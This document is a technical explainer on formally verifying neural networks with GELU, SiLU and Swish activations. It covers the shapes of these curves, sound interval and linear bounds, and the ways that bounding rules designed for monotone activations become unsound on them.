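# Verifying neural networks with GELU, SiLU and Swish activations

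## The verification problem and the shape of GELU, SiLU and Swish

Neural network verification is the effort to prove mathematically that a trained neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given region. Testing is weaker because it covers only a finite list of inputs, and even a small region around one photograph contains far too many variants to run. The field has its own tools, file formats and yearly competition. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of benchmark problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

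Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to each resulting number, which is called the neuron's pre-activation. Without activation functions, the network would be a single affine map, and its properties would be easy to prove. For years the usual activation function was the ReLU, $\max(x, 0)$. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) still described it as the most successful and widely used one, and verification research developed mostly around ReLU networks.

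Many later models use smoother activation functions. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, list GELU in GPT, BERT and Vision Transformers, and Swish or its variants in LLaMA (where it is part of a gated layer, SwiGLU) and in the image detectors YOLOv4 and YOLOv7. Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations*, also say GELU is widely adopted in state-of-the-art language models, though the models they cite date from 2019 and 2020. A verifier has to handle the fact that GELU, SiLU and Swish all dip below zero before they rise, and that their curvature changes sign twice.

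### What a verifier has to prove

The formulation of Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, is the common one. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the region of allowed inputs, and let $h(x)$ be a number, computed from the network's output, that is positive exactly when the output is acceptable. The task is to prove

$$h(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{C}.$$

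Image robustness is the usual example. A classifier gives each class a score, and $h$ is the margin between the score of the correct class $c$ and the highest score among the other classes, $h(x) = \min_{i \neq c}\,(f_c(x) - f_i(x))$. The region is a small box around one image $x_0$, in which each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others. If the margin stays positive throughout the box, no such change can alter the classification. One can handle the minimum by treating each difference $f_c - f_i$ as a separate problem, and each difference is a linear function of the network's output.

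Other problems have the same form. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), the box contains symbols received over a communication channel instead of pixels. Shi and colleagues also verify computations that combine a network with the equations of an electricity grid.

The sign of the exact minimum of $h$ over the box would settle the question. However, computing exact bounds is NP-complete, so in practice every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the minimum, which takes less computation. Such a bound is sound if it holds for every input in the region, and a verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. A positive lower bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the network may be safe and the bound loose. A verifier is complete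 if it can prove every true property, so one that computes a single quick bound and stops is sound but not complete.

### The three functions

GELU, SiLU and Swish each multiply the input by a gate, a factor between 0 and 1 that rises with the input:

$$\text{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x), \qquad \text{Swish}_\beta(x) = x\,\sigma(\beta x).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the standard normal distribution function, the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1 is below $x$, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that the ReLU fits the same pattern, with a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

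Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from random masking. If the input $x$ is kept with probability $\Phi(x)$ and otherwise replaced with zero, the average output is $x\,\Phi(x)$. Software often computes a close approximation that uses tanh. Their paper also names the SiLU, which performed slightly worse than GELU in their experiments. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed SiLU for networks that learn to play games. Ramachandran and colleagues found $x\,\sigma(\beta x)$ by an automated search through candidate formulas and named it Swish.

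Swish is a rescaled SiLU, since $\text{Swish}_\beta(x) = \text{SiLU}(\beta x)/\beta$ for positive $\beta$. The rescaling divides both coordinates of each point on the SiLU curve by $\beta$ and leaves the slope there unchanged. At $\beta = 0$ Swish is the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the ReLU. The parameter $\beta$ can be constant or learned. Ramachandran and colleagues found that the learned values in Mobile NASNet-A, an image network, were spread between 0 and 1.5 with a peak near 1, so a verifier may have to handle different Swish functions within the same model.

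**The dip.** For positive $x$ both factors grow with $x$, and the product rises. For negative $x$ they work against each other: as $x$ climbs towards zero its magnitude shrinks while the gate opens. Far to the left the opening of the gate has the larger effect and the product falls, and closer to zero the shrinking magnitude brings it back up. The turning point is where the derivative vanishes. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the derivatives are

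$$\text{GELU}'(x) = \Phi(x) + x\,\varphi(x), \qquad \text{SiLU}'(x) = \sigma(x)\,\bigl(1 + x(1-\sigma(x))\bigr).$$

GELU has a minimum of about $-0.170$ at $x \approx -0.752$. SiLU reaches its minimum where $x(1-\sigma(x)) = -1$, at $x \approx -1.278$. This condition is equivalent to $x\,\sigma(x) = x + 1$, so the minimum value is exactly $x + 1$, or about $-0.278$. General Swish has a minimum of about $-0.278/\beta$ at $x \approx -1.278/\beta$, as *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) also derives.

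Real networks do use this part of the curve. Ramachandran and colleagues plotted the pre-activations of a ResNet-32, a standard image classifier, after training with $\beta = 1$, and a large share fell between $-5$ and 0.

The second derivative of GELU is $\varphi(x)(2 - x^2)$. Because $\varphi$ is always positive, the sign depends only on $2 - x^2$, and the inflection points are exactly $\pm\sqrt{2} \approx \pm 1.414$. The curve bends upwards (convex) between these points and downwards (concave) on either side. The slope reaches its minimum and maximum at the inflection points. Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) derive these two values and the extremes of the second derivative in *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*. Rounded, the slope ranges from $-0.129$ to $1.129$, and the second derivative from $-0.108$ at $x = \pm 2$ to $0.798$ at zero. The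 upward bend in the middle is therefore much sharper than the downward bends outside it.

SiLU has the same pattern on a wider scale. Its second derivative is

$$\text{SiLU}''(x) = \sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))\,\bigl(2 + x(1 - 2\sigma(x))\bigr),$$

and it vanishes where $x \tanh(x/2) = 2$, that is at $x \approx \pm 2.399$. No closed formula gives these points, so a program has to find them numerically. Elfwing and colleagues had located them at about $\pm 2.4$ for another purpose: they proposed SiLU's derivative as an activation function in its own right, and these are its highest and lowest points. The slope of SiLU runs from about $-0.100$ to $1.100$, and the slope of every Swish with positive $\beta$ has the same range.

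Swish is close to GELU for a suitable $\beta$. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$, which is Swish with $\beta = 1.702$, as a quick approximation to GELU. Its minimum is at $x = -0.751$ and its inflection points are at $x = \pm 1.410$, almost the same places as GELU's, but its minimum value is $-0.164$, slightly shallower than GELU's. This difference is harmless for most uses, but it means that a bound for one function cannot be used as a proof about the other.

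**A symmetry.** All three functions satisfy

$$f(x) - f(-x) = x.$$

For both the normal distribution function and the sigmoid, the gate at $x$ and the gate at $-x$ add up to 1. So $f(x) - f(-x) = x\Phi(x) + x\Phi(-x) = x$, and the same holds with $\sigma(\beta x)$ in place of $\Phi(x)$. The slopes at $x$ and $-x$ therefore add up to 1, and the slope exceeds 1 at $x$ by as much as it falls below 0 at $-x$. It first passes 1 at the mirror image of the minimum ($0.752$ for GELU, $1.278$ for SiLU). The inflection points are symmetric about zero. For positive $x$, the distance from $f(x)$ up to the line $y = x$ equals the depth of the curve below zero at $-x$, so SiLU never differs from the ReLU by more than 0.278, and GELU never by more than 0.170.

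Far to the left each function approaches 0 from below, and far to the right it approaches $x$ from below, but GELU does so much faster than SiLU. For negative $x$, GELU lies between $-\varphi(x)$ and 0, and $\varphi$ shrinks like $e^{-x^2/2}$, while SiLU shrinks only like $|x|e^{-|x|}$. At $x = -3$ GELU is about $-0.004$ and SiLU about $-0.142$. At $x = -5$ GELU is within two millionths of zero, while SiLU is still about $-0.033$. Yakovlev and Puchkin show that beyond a distance $A$ from zero, both GELU and its slope are within $2e^{-A^2/4}$ of their limiting forms. A neuron whose pre-activation stays far from zero is therefore almost linear, and this happens closer to zero with GELU than with SiLU.

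The table sets GELU and SiLU beside the ReLU and the sigmoid, the curves for which researchers designed many of the existing bounds.

| | ReLU | Sigmoid | GELU | SiLU (Swish with β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it falls | nowhere | nowhere | left of −0.752 | left of −1.278 |
| Lowest value | 0, at every x ≤ 0 | none; approaches 0 | −0.170 | −0.278 |
| Bend | two straight pieces, kink at 0 | convex, then concave | concave, convex, concave | concave, convex, concave |
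| Inflection points | none | 0 | ±1.414 | ±2.399 |
| Slope | 0 or 1 | between 0 and 0.25 | −0.129 to 1.129 | −0.100 to 1.100 |
| Far to the right | equals x | approaches 1 | approaches x | approaches x |

The same literature also covers two related activations, Mish and HardSwish. Mish is $x \tanh(\ln(1+e^x))$, with a minimum of about $-0.309$ near $x = -1.192$. Its gate equals 0.6 at zero instead of one half, so it lacks the symmetry described above. HardSwish replaces the sigmoid with a linear ramp that rises from 0 at $x = -3$ to 1 at $x = 3$. It keeps the symmetry and consists of a parabola between two straight pieces.

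### Intervals, lines and one step backwards

The cheapest sound bound records a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network and nothing else. Take a layer $z = Wx + b$ whose inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$. To make $z$ as small as possible, set each input with a positive weight to its lower limit and each input with a negative weight to its upper limit:

$$\underline{z} = W^{+}\underline{x} + W^{-}\overline{x} + b,$$

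where $W^+$ and $W^-$ hold the positive and the negative weights. Swapping the limits gives $\overline{z}$. The result is the pre-activation interval $[l, u]$ of each neuron. The smallest and largest values of the activation function on $[l, u]$ become the limits for the next layer, and so on to the output.

Interval bounds are loose because they don't account for neurons sharing inputs. Two neurons may reach their worst values at different inputs, but the interval calculation treats them as if they could do so at the same input. In a small example in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), intervals put a ReLU network's output between $-56$ and 32, while exact optimisation puts it between $-33.0$ and 18.89. The bounds tend to get looser with each layer.

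A linear relaxation keeps some of the lost connection. It encloses the activation function between two straight lines,

$$\underline{a}\,x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,x + \overline{b} \qquad \text{for all } x \in [l, u],$$

so that the bound on a neuron's output still depends on its input. For a ReLU whose interval contains zero, the upper line is the chord, the straight line through the graph's endpoints $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The lower line is $\alpha x$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is itself a straight line there and the relaxation is exact.

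For GELU, consider the interval $[-1, 1]$. It lies between the inflection points, so the curve is convex on it. A convex curve lies below its chord and above each of its tangents. The endpoint values are $-0.1587$ and $0.8413$, and the chord has slope exactly $\tfrac12$, as the symmetry requires of every interval centred on zero. The tangent at zero also has slope $\tfrac12$. Hence

$$0.5\,x \;\le\; \text{GELU}(x) \;\le\; 0.5\,x + 0.342 \qquad \text{on } [-1, 1],$$

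with the constant rounded up to keep the upper line above the curve.

Bound propagation carries such lines backwards from the output to the input. A toy network is enough to show one step. It has two inputs, both 0 at the reference point, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The hidden pre-activations are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$, so each lies in $[-1, 1]$. The quantity to prove positive is

$$h = \text{GELU}(z_1) - \text{GELU}(z_2) + 0.9.$$

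Intervals fail here. GELU ranges from $-0.170$ to $0.841$ on $[-1, 1]$, and the worst combination gives $-0.170 - 0.841 + 0.9 = -0.111$.

With lines, the sign of each coefficient decides which line to use. $\text{GELU}(z_1)$ has the coefficient $+1$. A smaller value makes $h$ smaller, so the safe replacement is the lower line. $\text{GELU}(z_2)$ has the coefficient $-1$. A larger value makes $h$ smaller, so the safe replacement is the upper line. This gives

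$$h \;\ge\; 0.5\,z_1 - (0.5\,z_2 + 0.342) + 0.9 \;=\; 0.5\,(z_1 - z_2) + 0.558.$$

Since $z_1 - z_2 = 2x_2$, the right-hand side is $x_2 + 0.558$. The input $x_1$ has cancelled, which interval arithmetic cannot capture. The smallest allowed $x_2$ is $-0.5$, so $h \ge 0.058$ everywhere in the box, and the property holds.

Using the lower line for both neurons would have given a false proof that $h \ge x_2 + 0.9 \ge 0.4$. At $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_2 = -0.5$, the pre-activations are 0 and 1, and $h$ is $0.9 - 0.841 = 0.059$, which is its true minimum. The correct bound of 0.058 is this close only because both lines touch the curve at this input, and bounds on real networks are rarely as tight.

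Shi and colleagues write the same rule for whole layers. Suppose the current bound is $h \ge A_i \hat{x}_i + c$, where $\hat{x}_i$ is the output of layer $i$. Split $A_i$ into its positive entries $A_{i,+}$ and negative entries $A_{i,-}$, and substitute the lines:

$$A_{i-1} = A_{i,+}\,\underline{a}_i + A_{i,-}\,\overline{a}_i, \qquad c \;\leftarrow\; c + A_{i,+}\,\underline{b}_i + A_{i,-}\,\overline{b}_i.$$

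A linear layer needs no relaxation because it is its own lower and upper linear bound, so all the looseness comes from the activation functions and other nonlinear operations. When the substitution reaches the input, the bound has the form $A_0 x + c$. Its minimum over the box is $A_0 x_0 - \epsilon \lVert A_0 \rVert_1 + c$, which is reached by moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the bound.

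A verifier needs the interval $[l, u]$ for each relaxation before it can compute the bounding lines. Verifiers usually obtain this interval by treating each earlier layer as the output and running the same backward procedure on it, so the running time grows with the square of the number of layers, as Kern and colleagues note. Loose lines early in the network widen the intervals in later layers, which makes the lines there looser too. A small improvement in the enclosure of a single GELU can therefore matter more than its size suggests.

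*Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* ranks the main methods by speed and precision. Interval bounds are the fastest and loosest. DeepPoly makes one backward pass with fixed lines. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines by gradient descent, which takes longer but gives the tightest bounds of the three.

Even well-chosen lines leave a gap, so some true properties cannot be proved. Branch and bound narrows the gap by splitting the problem into smaller cases and bounding each separately. For ReLU networks, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as the way to recover completeness, since splitting a neuron's interval at zero makes the ReLU linear in each case and leaves no relaxation error. GELU, SiLU and Swish with positive $\beta$ are not linear on any interval, so a split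 leaves two shorter curved pieces, each of which still needs a line above it and a line below it.

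## Why bounds made for monotone functions fail

Many of the rules that supply these lines come from work on the ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh, which never fall as the input grows. On GELU, SiLU or Swish, such a rule may be unsound, or sound but loose. A tool may also not support the activation, so the user gets no bound. Unsoundness is the most dangerous failure and the hardest to notice, because the verifier still reports success.

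### Evaluating only the endpoints

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines a function $f$ as monotonically increasing if $x \ge y$ implies $f(x) \ge f(y)$. The ReLU and the sigmoid are both monotonically increasing. For such a function, $l \le x \le u$ implies $f(l) \le f(x) \le f(u)$, so interval arithmetic only needs to evaluate $f$ at $l$ and $u$ for each neuron.

On $[-3, 0]$ this endpoint rule gives GELU the range $[-0.004, 0]$. The true range is $[-0.170, 0]$, because the minimum at $x \approx -0.752$ lies inside the interval. Suppose a verifier must prove that $h = \text{GELU}(z) + 0.1$ is positive for all $z$ in $[-3, 0]$. The endpoint rule gives $h \ge 0.096$, so the verifier reports that the property holds, even though $h$ is $-0.070$ at $z = -0.752$.

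On an interval to the left of the minimum, the mistake is detectable because the rule returns a lower limit above the upper one. For example, GELU falls from $-0.046$ to $-0.159$ on $[-2, -1]$. A program can repair this case by using the smaller endpoint value as the lower limit and the larger as the upper limit. The upper limit is then correct on every interval, since a function that falls and then rises has its maximum at one of the ends. The lower limit is still wrong whenever the minimum lies inside the interval, which means $l < -0.752 < u$ for GELU and $l < -1.278 < u$ for SiLU. The error can be up to 0.170 for GELU and 0.278 for SiLU.

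More sample points reduce the error but don't make the rule sound. Evaluating GELU at every half unit on $[-3, 0]$ gives a lowest value of $-0.159$, at $x = -1$, which is still above the true minimum. The smallest sampled value cannot be below the minimum, so it is a valid lower bound only if a sample falls exactly on the minimum. A proof needs either the location of the minimum or a limit on how much the function can change between samples.

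GELU's slope is also non-monotone, so its values at the ends of an interval may not bound it. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) uses differential verification, which bounds how far two networks can differ, and this requires bounds on GELU's slope over an interval. On $[-3, 0]$, the slope is $-0.012$ at the left end and $0.5$ at the right end, but it drops to $-0.129$ at the inflection point $-\sqrt{2}$. The method therefore evaluates the slope at both ends and at any inflection point inside the interval, then takes the smallest and largest values. These bound the slope over the whole interval because it is monotone between neighbouring evaluation points.

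### Recipes for convex and S-shaped curves

Linear relaxations can fail too. The recipe for convex functions, with the chord above and a tangent below, gave correct bounds for GELU on $[-1, 1]$ but fails on its tails. The recipe works on every interval for convex activations. *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions* (Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber, 2022) lists the ReLU, the exponential linear unit (ELU) and softplus among these.

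GELU is concave to the left of $-\sqrt{2}$, which includes most of the interval $[-3, -1]$. The chord from $(-3, -0.004)$ to $(-1, -0.159)$ is at $-0.081$ when $x = -2$, while GELU is $-0.046$. The chord is therefore 0.035 below the curve at that point, so it is not a valid upper bound.

The lower line, the tangent at $-2$, fails on the same interval. Its slope is $-0.085$, so it is $0.040$ at $x = -3$, where GELU is $-0.004$, and $-0.131$ at $x = -1$, where GELU is $-0.159$. It lies above the curve everywhere on the interval except at the point of contact. The two lines would be valid bounds here if the tangent were used as the upper bound and the chord as the lower. Because $f(x) - f(-x) = x$, the chord and the tangent at 2 have the same errors on $[1, 3]$.

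The recipe for the sigmoid allows for one change of curvature. Wilhelm and colleagues call a function convexoconcave if it is convex up to an inflection point and concave after it. If the interval lies entirely on the convex side, the chord is the upper line and a tangent is the lower line. If it lies entirely on the concave side, the chord is the lower line and a tangent is the upper line. If the interval contains the inflection point, the upper line starts at the left endpoint of the curve and is tangent to the concave part, while the lower line is tangent to the convex part and ends at the right endpoint. If either line has no such point of tangency within the interval, the chord replaces it. Tangents further to the left in the convex part are also valid lower lines, so the verifier has some freedom to tune the slope.

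Code for bounding the sigmoid is written for an inflection point at zero, so it would treat GELU as concave on $[0, 1]$ and use the chord as the lower bound. At $x = 0.5$, the chord is $0.421$ and GELU is $0.346$, so the bound is false.

GELU has two inflection points, at $-\sqrt{2}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, so moving the recipe's single inflection point to either one can still give invalid bounds. On $[-3, 3]$, which contains both, a recipe that uses only $\sqrt{2}$ treats everything to the left of it as convex and allows the tangent at $-2$ as a lower line. This is the same line that was too high at $x = -3$ before. If the recipe is mirrored for curves that are concave first and convex afterwards, and uses only $-\sqrt{2}$, it allows the tangent at $2$ as a lower line. That tangent reaches $3.040$ at $x = 3$, where GELU is $2.996$.

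The search for the upper line has a different problem on $[-3, 3]$. The recipe calls for a line that starts at $(-3, -0.004)$ and is tangent to the curve to the right of $\sqrt{2}$. No such line exists, because any line from the left endpoint to a point in that region has a slope below 1, while the curve's slope there is above 1. A program that uses the chord when its search fails still gets a valid upper line here, though not for the reason its author intended, but a program that accepts the last point its search tried isn't guaranteed one.

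The sigmoid procedure still works on intervals that contain only one of the two inflection points, if mirrored where necessary. Shi and colleagues use it this way for GELU when the interval lies entirely on one side of zero. Wilhelm and colleagues derive a separate rule for intervals that contain both points.

### From an output back to an input

The bounds so far run from a neuron's input to its output, but a verifier can also work backward from the network's output. To rule out a counterexample, it can assume that the output is unacceptable, $h(x) \le 0$, and work out which values the earlier neurons could then have. If this output constraint shortens some pre-activation intervals, their relaxations get tighter. The open-source bound propagation library auto_LiRPA includes a method of this kind called INVPROP.

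With an increasing activation, a constraint on one neuron's output gives a single interval of inputs. For example, if $\sigma(x) \ge 0.3$, then $x$ is at least the single input where the sigmoid equals 0.3. But GELU takes every value strictly between $-0.170$ and 0 twice, once as it falls and once as it rises. It equals $-0.1$, for instance, at both $x \approx -1.502$ and $x \approx -0.249$.

Suppose that the pre-activation lies in $[-3, 1]$ and that the verifier has established $\text{GELU}(x) \ge -0.1$. The inputs that remain possible are

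$$[-3, -1.502] \;\cup\; [-0.249, 1],$$

two separate intervals with a gap where the dip is too deep. A routine that inverts only the rising branch would keep $[-0.249, 1]$ and discard the left piece. This is unsound, since a counterexample may lie in the left piece. Storing the smallest single interval that covers both pieces is sound, but that interval is $[-3, 1]$ again, so the constraint has taught the verifier nothing about this neuron.

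A linear relaxation has the same limit. On $[-3, 1]$ the upper line for GELU is the chord, which never falls below $-0.004$. The relaxation therefore allows every input in the interval to have an output of at least $-0.1$, so it cannot exclude the inputs in the gap between the two pieces. To exclude them, the verifier would have to treat the pieces as separate cases and bound each.

An upper limit on the output leaves a single interval of possible inputs. For example, $\text{GELU}(x) \le -0.1$ gives $[-1.502, -0.249]$. A positive lower limit, such as $\text{GELU}(x) \ge 0.2$, also leaves one interval, because the function takes each positive value only once. The inputs split into two intervals only when the lower limit is between $-0.170$ and 0 for GELU, or between $-0.278$ and 0 for SiLU. The lack of an inverse for these functions also shows in the benchmark of activation-function code in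 *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), where the properties that involve an inverse function concern only the logistic sigmoid and tanh.

### Treating the activation as a product

We can compute a sound bound for GELU without knowing its shape. GELU is the product $x\,\Phi(x)$, and each factor is easy to bound because both increase with $x$. On $[-3, 0]$, $x$ lies in $[-3, 0]$ and $\Phi(x)$ lies in $[0.001, 0.5]$. The smallest product of values from these two ranges is $-3 \times 0.5 = -1.5$, and the largest is 0. The resulting bound, $[-1.5, 0]$, contains the true range $[-0.170, 0]$ but is almost nine times as wide.

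The value $-1.5$ would need $x = -3$ and a gate of 0.5 at the same time, but the gate is 0.5 only at $x = 0$ and is close to 0 at $x = -3$. Interval multiplication ignores that both factors depend on the same $x$, so it combines values that never occur together. Wilhelm and colleagues call this the dependency problem, the overestimation that arises when a calculation with sets treats repeated occurrences of one variable as if they were independent. For example, $x - x$ is always zero, but its interval bound for $x$ in $[0, 1]$ is $[-1, 1]$.

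The product form gives looser bounds on wider intervals. On $[l, 0]$ its lower bound is $l/2$, which decreases without limit as $l$ does, while GELU never goes below $-0.170$. SiLU has the same product bound on $[-3, 0]$ because its gate is also 0.5 at zero, but its minimum is lower than GELU's, so the bound is too low by a smaller factor. For GELU, splitting $[-3, 0]$ into three pieces of length 1 and bounding the product on each raises the lowest bound from $-1.5$ to $-0.5$.

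The bounds also depend on which of several equivalent formulas is used. GELU can be written as $x/2 + x\,(\Phi(x) - \tfrac12)$, and bounding that expression term by term on $[-3, 0]$ gives $[-1.5, 1.496]$, so the upper limit is now wrong too. Wilhelm and colleagues found similar differences among other activations. Some of these can be rewritten in a better form (the bipolar sigmoid, for example, equals $\tanh(x/2)$), but such a form is not always available.

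Lines recover part of what intervals lose. For a product $xy$ with $x \in [\underline{x}, \overline{x}]$ and $y \in [\underline{y}, \overline{y}]$, Shi and colleagues start from two valid lower bounds,

$$xy \;\ge\; \underline{y}\,x + \underline{x}\,y - \underline{x}\,\underline{y}, \qquad xy \;\ge\; \overline{y}\,x + \overline{x}\,y - \overline{x}\,\overline{y},$$

and mix them with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which the verifier can tune. Any such mixture of two sound bounds is sound.

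For GELU on $[-3, 0]$, $y$ is the gate $\Phi(x)$. The second bound becomes $0.5\,x$, which falls to $-1.5$ at $x = -3$. The first contains $-3\,\Phi(x)$, so it needs an upper line for the gate. $\Phi$ is convex for negative inputs, so its chord gives $\Phi(x) \le 0.5 + 0.166\,x$. After substitution, the first bound is about $-1.496 - 0.497\,x$, which is almost exact at $x = -3$ but falls to $-1.496$ at $x = 0$. Mixing the two bounds in nearly equal parts cancels the slopes and leaves a horizontal line at about $-0.75$, the highest minimum that any weight gives over the interval. Tuning the weight therefore cuts the error in the lower limit by slightly more than half, but a line designed for GELU can lie at $-0.170$.

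Wilhelm and colleagues compared envelopes designed for GELU and SiLU with the product form on small networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons each and random weights. They used curved relaxations instead of straight lines because they wanted to find the optimum of problems that contain a trained network. The designed envelopes gave tighter bounds on the output.

### Why verifiers decompose anyway

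Decomposition is popular because it is general. auto_LiRPA goes through the network's computation graph, the record of every operation from input to output, and derives bounds for each node in turn. If each operation has a sound rule, the whole calculation is sound, whatever function the operations compute together. When the graph stores SiLU as a sigmoid followed by a multiplication, the library needs no separate rule for SiLU. Writing dedicated rules takes work. Kern and colleagues counted 1,340 lines of code in α-CROWN for the relaxations of the activation functions that both it and their own tool support.

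Splitting an activation into several nonlinear operations slows verification as well as loosening the bounds. Each extra operation needs its own relaxation, and therefore another backward pass. Kern and colleagues describe this as greater effective depth. Since the running time grows with the square of the number of layers, replacing every activation with two nonlinear operations can multiply the running time by about four, and replacing it with three can multiply it by about nine. These figures are rough, because the time per pass also depends on the width of the layers and on the operations themselves.

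In optimisation problems tested by Wilhelm and colleagues, tighter envelopes shortened the total solution time considerably because the solver had fewer subproblems to examine, even though each envelope took longer to evaluate. For a single SiLU activation on $[-3, 3]$, their envelope took 1.41 microseconds and the product form 0.19. For GELU the times were 249 and 135 microseconds. The envelopes are slower to evaluate because the program must solve an equation to find each point of contact with the curve. In bound propagation, a dedicated rule also keeps the graph shallow. Kern and colleagues measured heavy losses in α-CROWN's results on Swish and Mish networks.

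### What the tools support

A verifier's name alone does not show which kind of bound a GELU network will get. α,β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN with branch and bound and won the yearly competition from 2021 to 2025, originally had no tunable relaxation for GELU. Shi and colleagues added one, along with relaxations for multiplication and sine. In the version that Kern and colleagues tested, α-CROWN has its own relaxation for GELU but breaks Mish into many elementary functions. In the same comparison, SOL and LinSyn, which compute bounding lines for each interval on demand, handle GELU and Swish but do not support Mish.

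NNV, a verification toolbox for MATLAB, has no built-in layer for GELU, SiLU or Swish. NNV's *Supported Architectures & Layers* includes Vision Transformers among the network types, but the only activation layers it lists are ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softmax and a few step-like or piecewise linear functions. The complete list of 48 layers in NNV's *Layer Types* doesn't include the three activations. A user who wants to verify a Vision Transformer with GELU can write the missing layer using NNV's base class for custom activations.

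MATLAB's *estimateNetworkOutputBounds* function offers α-CROWN as an option, but according to its documentation, only networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU layers benefit. If a network's only activations are smooth, α-CROWN would take longer and use more memory without tightening the bounds. For models in PyTorch or ONNX format, the function can call α,β-CROWN instead.

A rule written specifically for GELU can still be unsound. LeanDojo's *GELU Operator Bounds* documents code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that computes both intervals and lines for GELU. The code computes the interval from samples at the endpoints and at one fixed estimate of the critical point. LeanDojo places GELU's "small bump" near $x = -1.5$, twice as far from zero as the real minimum. If the fixed estimate were there, the lower bound on $[-3, 0]$ would be $-0.100$, which is above the true minimum of $-0.170$.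 For general number types, the code uses a ReLU-shaped substitute, which omits the dip.

The description of the lines has a more basic error. It prescribes the chord as the upper line where the curve is concave and a tangent where it is convex, which is backwards. On $[-1, 1]$, where GELU is convex, the tangent at zero reaches only $0.5$ at $x = 1$, while GELU is $0.841$. LeanDojo states that these rules are estimates, not theorems, and that any proof using them must state their soundness as an assumption. For GELU, that assumption would be false if the code follows the description. Lean would still accept the proof, because it checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

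auto_LiRPA lets users replace a decomposition with a dedicated bounding rule. According to its *Custom Operators*, the user wraps the activation in a function that the library can recognise in the graph, calls that function from a PyTorch module, and writes a class containing the rule. A dictionary entry links the function to the class, and the library then treats the activation as one node. The user still has to work out which lines are valid bounds on which intervals.

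## Cutting the input interval at the minimum and the inflection points

For each pre-activation interval $[l, u]$, a bounding rule for GELU must give the range of outputs and two lines that bound the curve from below and above. The range depends on whether the interval contains the minimum. The lines depend on the inflection points, because a tangent lies below the curve where the curve is convex and above it where the curve is concave. Cutting the interval at these points only determines which formula applies. The neuron keeps one pair of lines over all of $[l, u]$, whereas branch and bound treats each part as a separate case.

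### The exact output range

Write $f$ for GELU and $x^*\approx -0.752$ for the position of its minimum. Since $f$ falls up to $x^*$ and rises after it, at most three evaluations give the exact range:

$$\max_{[l,u]} f = \max(f(l), f(u)), \qquad \min_{[l,u]} f = \begin{cases} f(x^*) & \text{if } l < x^* < u,\\ \min(f(l), f(u)) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On $[-2, 1]$, the range of GELU is $[-0.170, 0.841]$, with the minimum inside the interval and the maximum at the right endpoint. On $[-3, -0.5]$, the range is $[-0.170, -0.004]$, and the maximum is at the left endpoint. A program therefore has to compare the values at both endpoints to find the maximum, even when the interval contains the minimum.

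A program can store $f(x^*)$ as a constant if the constant does not exceed the true minimum. GELU's minimum is $-0.16997$, so $-0.170$ is safe. SiLU's minimum is $-0.27846$, so $-0.278$ is slightly too high to be a sound lower bound. The program should store $-0.279$ or a more precise value rounded down.

### Checking a line at a few points

A line lies on or above a curve throughout an interval if it does so at the endpoints and at the few interior points where the two have the same slope. This is because the gap between the line and the curve is smallest either at an endpoint or where the slope of the gap is zero, which is where the two slopes are equal.

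Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use this fact for S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid. Their system lets a model's owner prove that the model is robust without revealing its weights, so each check has to take little computation. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, so each line needs four checks, including the endpoints. Their lemma assumes an increasing function with one inflection point, but the argument about the gap holds without either condition. Kern and colleagues prove the result for differentiable activations in general and use it to construct tunable lines.

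Four checks are also enough for GELU, whose slope switches between rising and falling only at $x = \pm\sqrt2$. Each slope from 0 to 1 therefore occurs only once, between $x = -0.752$ and $x = 0.752$. Each slope between $-0.129$ and 0 occurs twice, once on each side of $x = -\sqrt2$, and each slope between 1 and $1.129$ occurs once on each side of $x = \sqrt2$.

These checks test a line that someone has already chosen. To find good lines in the first place, the verifier can use the curvature.

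### Intervals on one side of zero

An interval that lies entirely on one side of zero contains at most one of GELU's inflection points, so Shi and colleagues can use the recipe for S-shaped functions there. If the interval contains none, the chord bounds the curve on one side and any tangent bounds it on the other.

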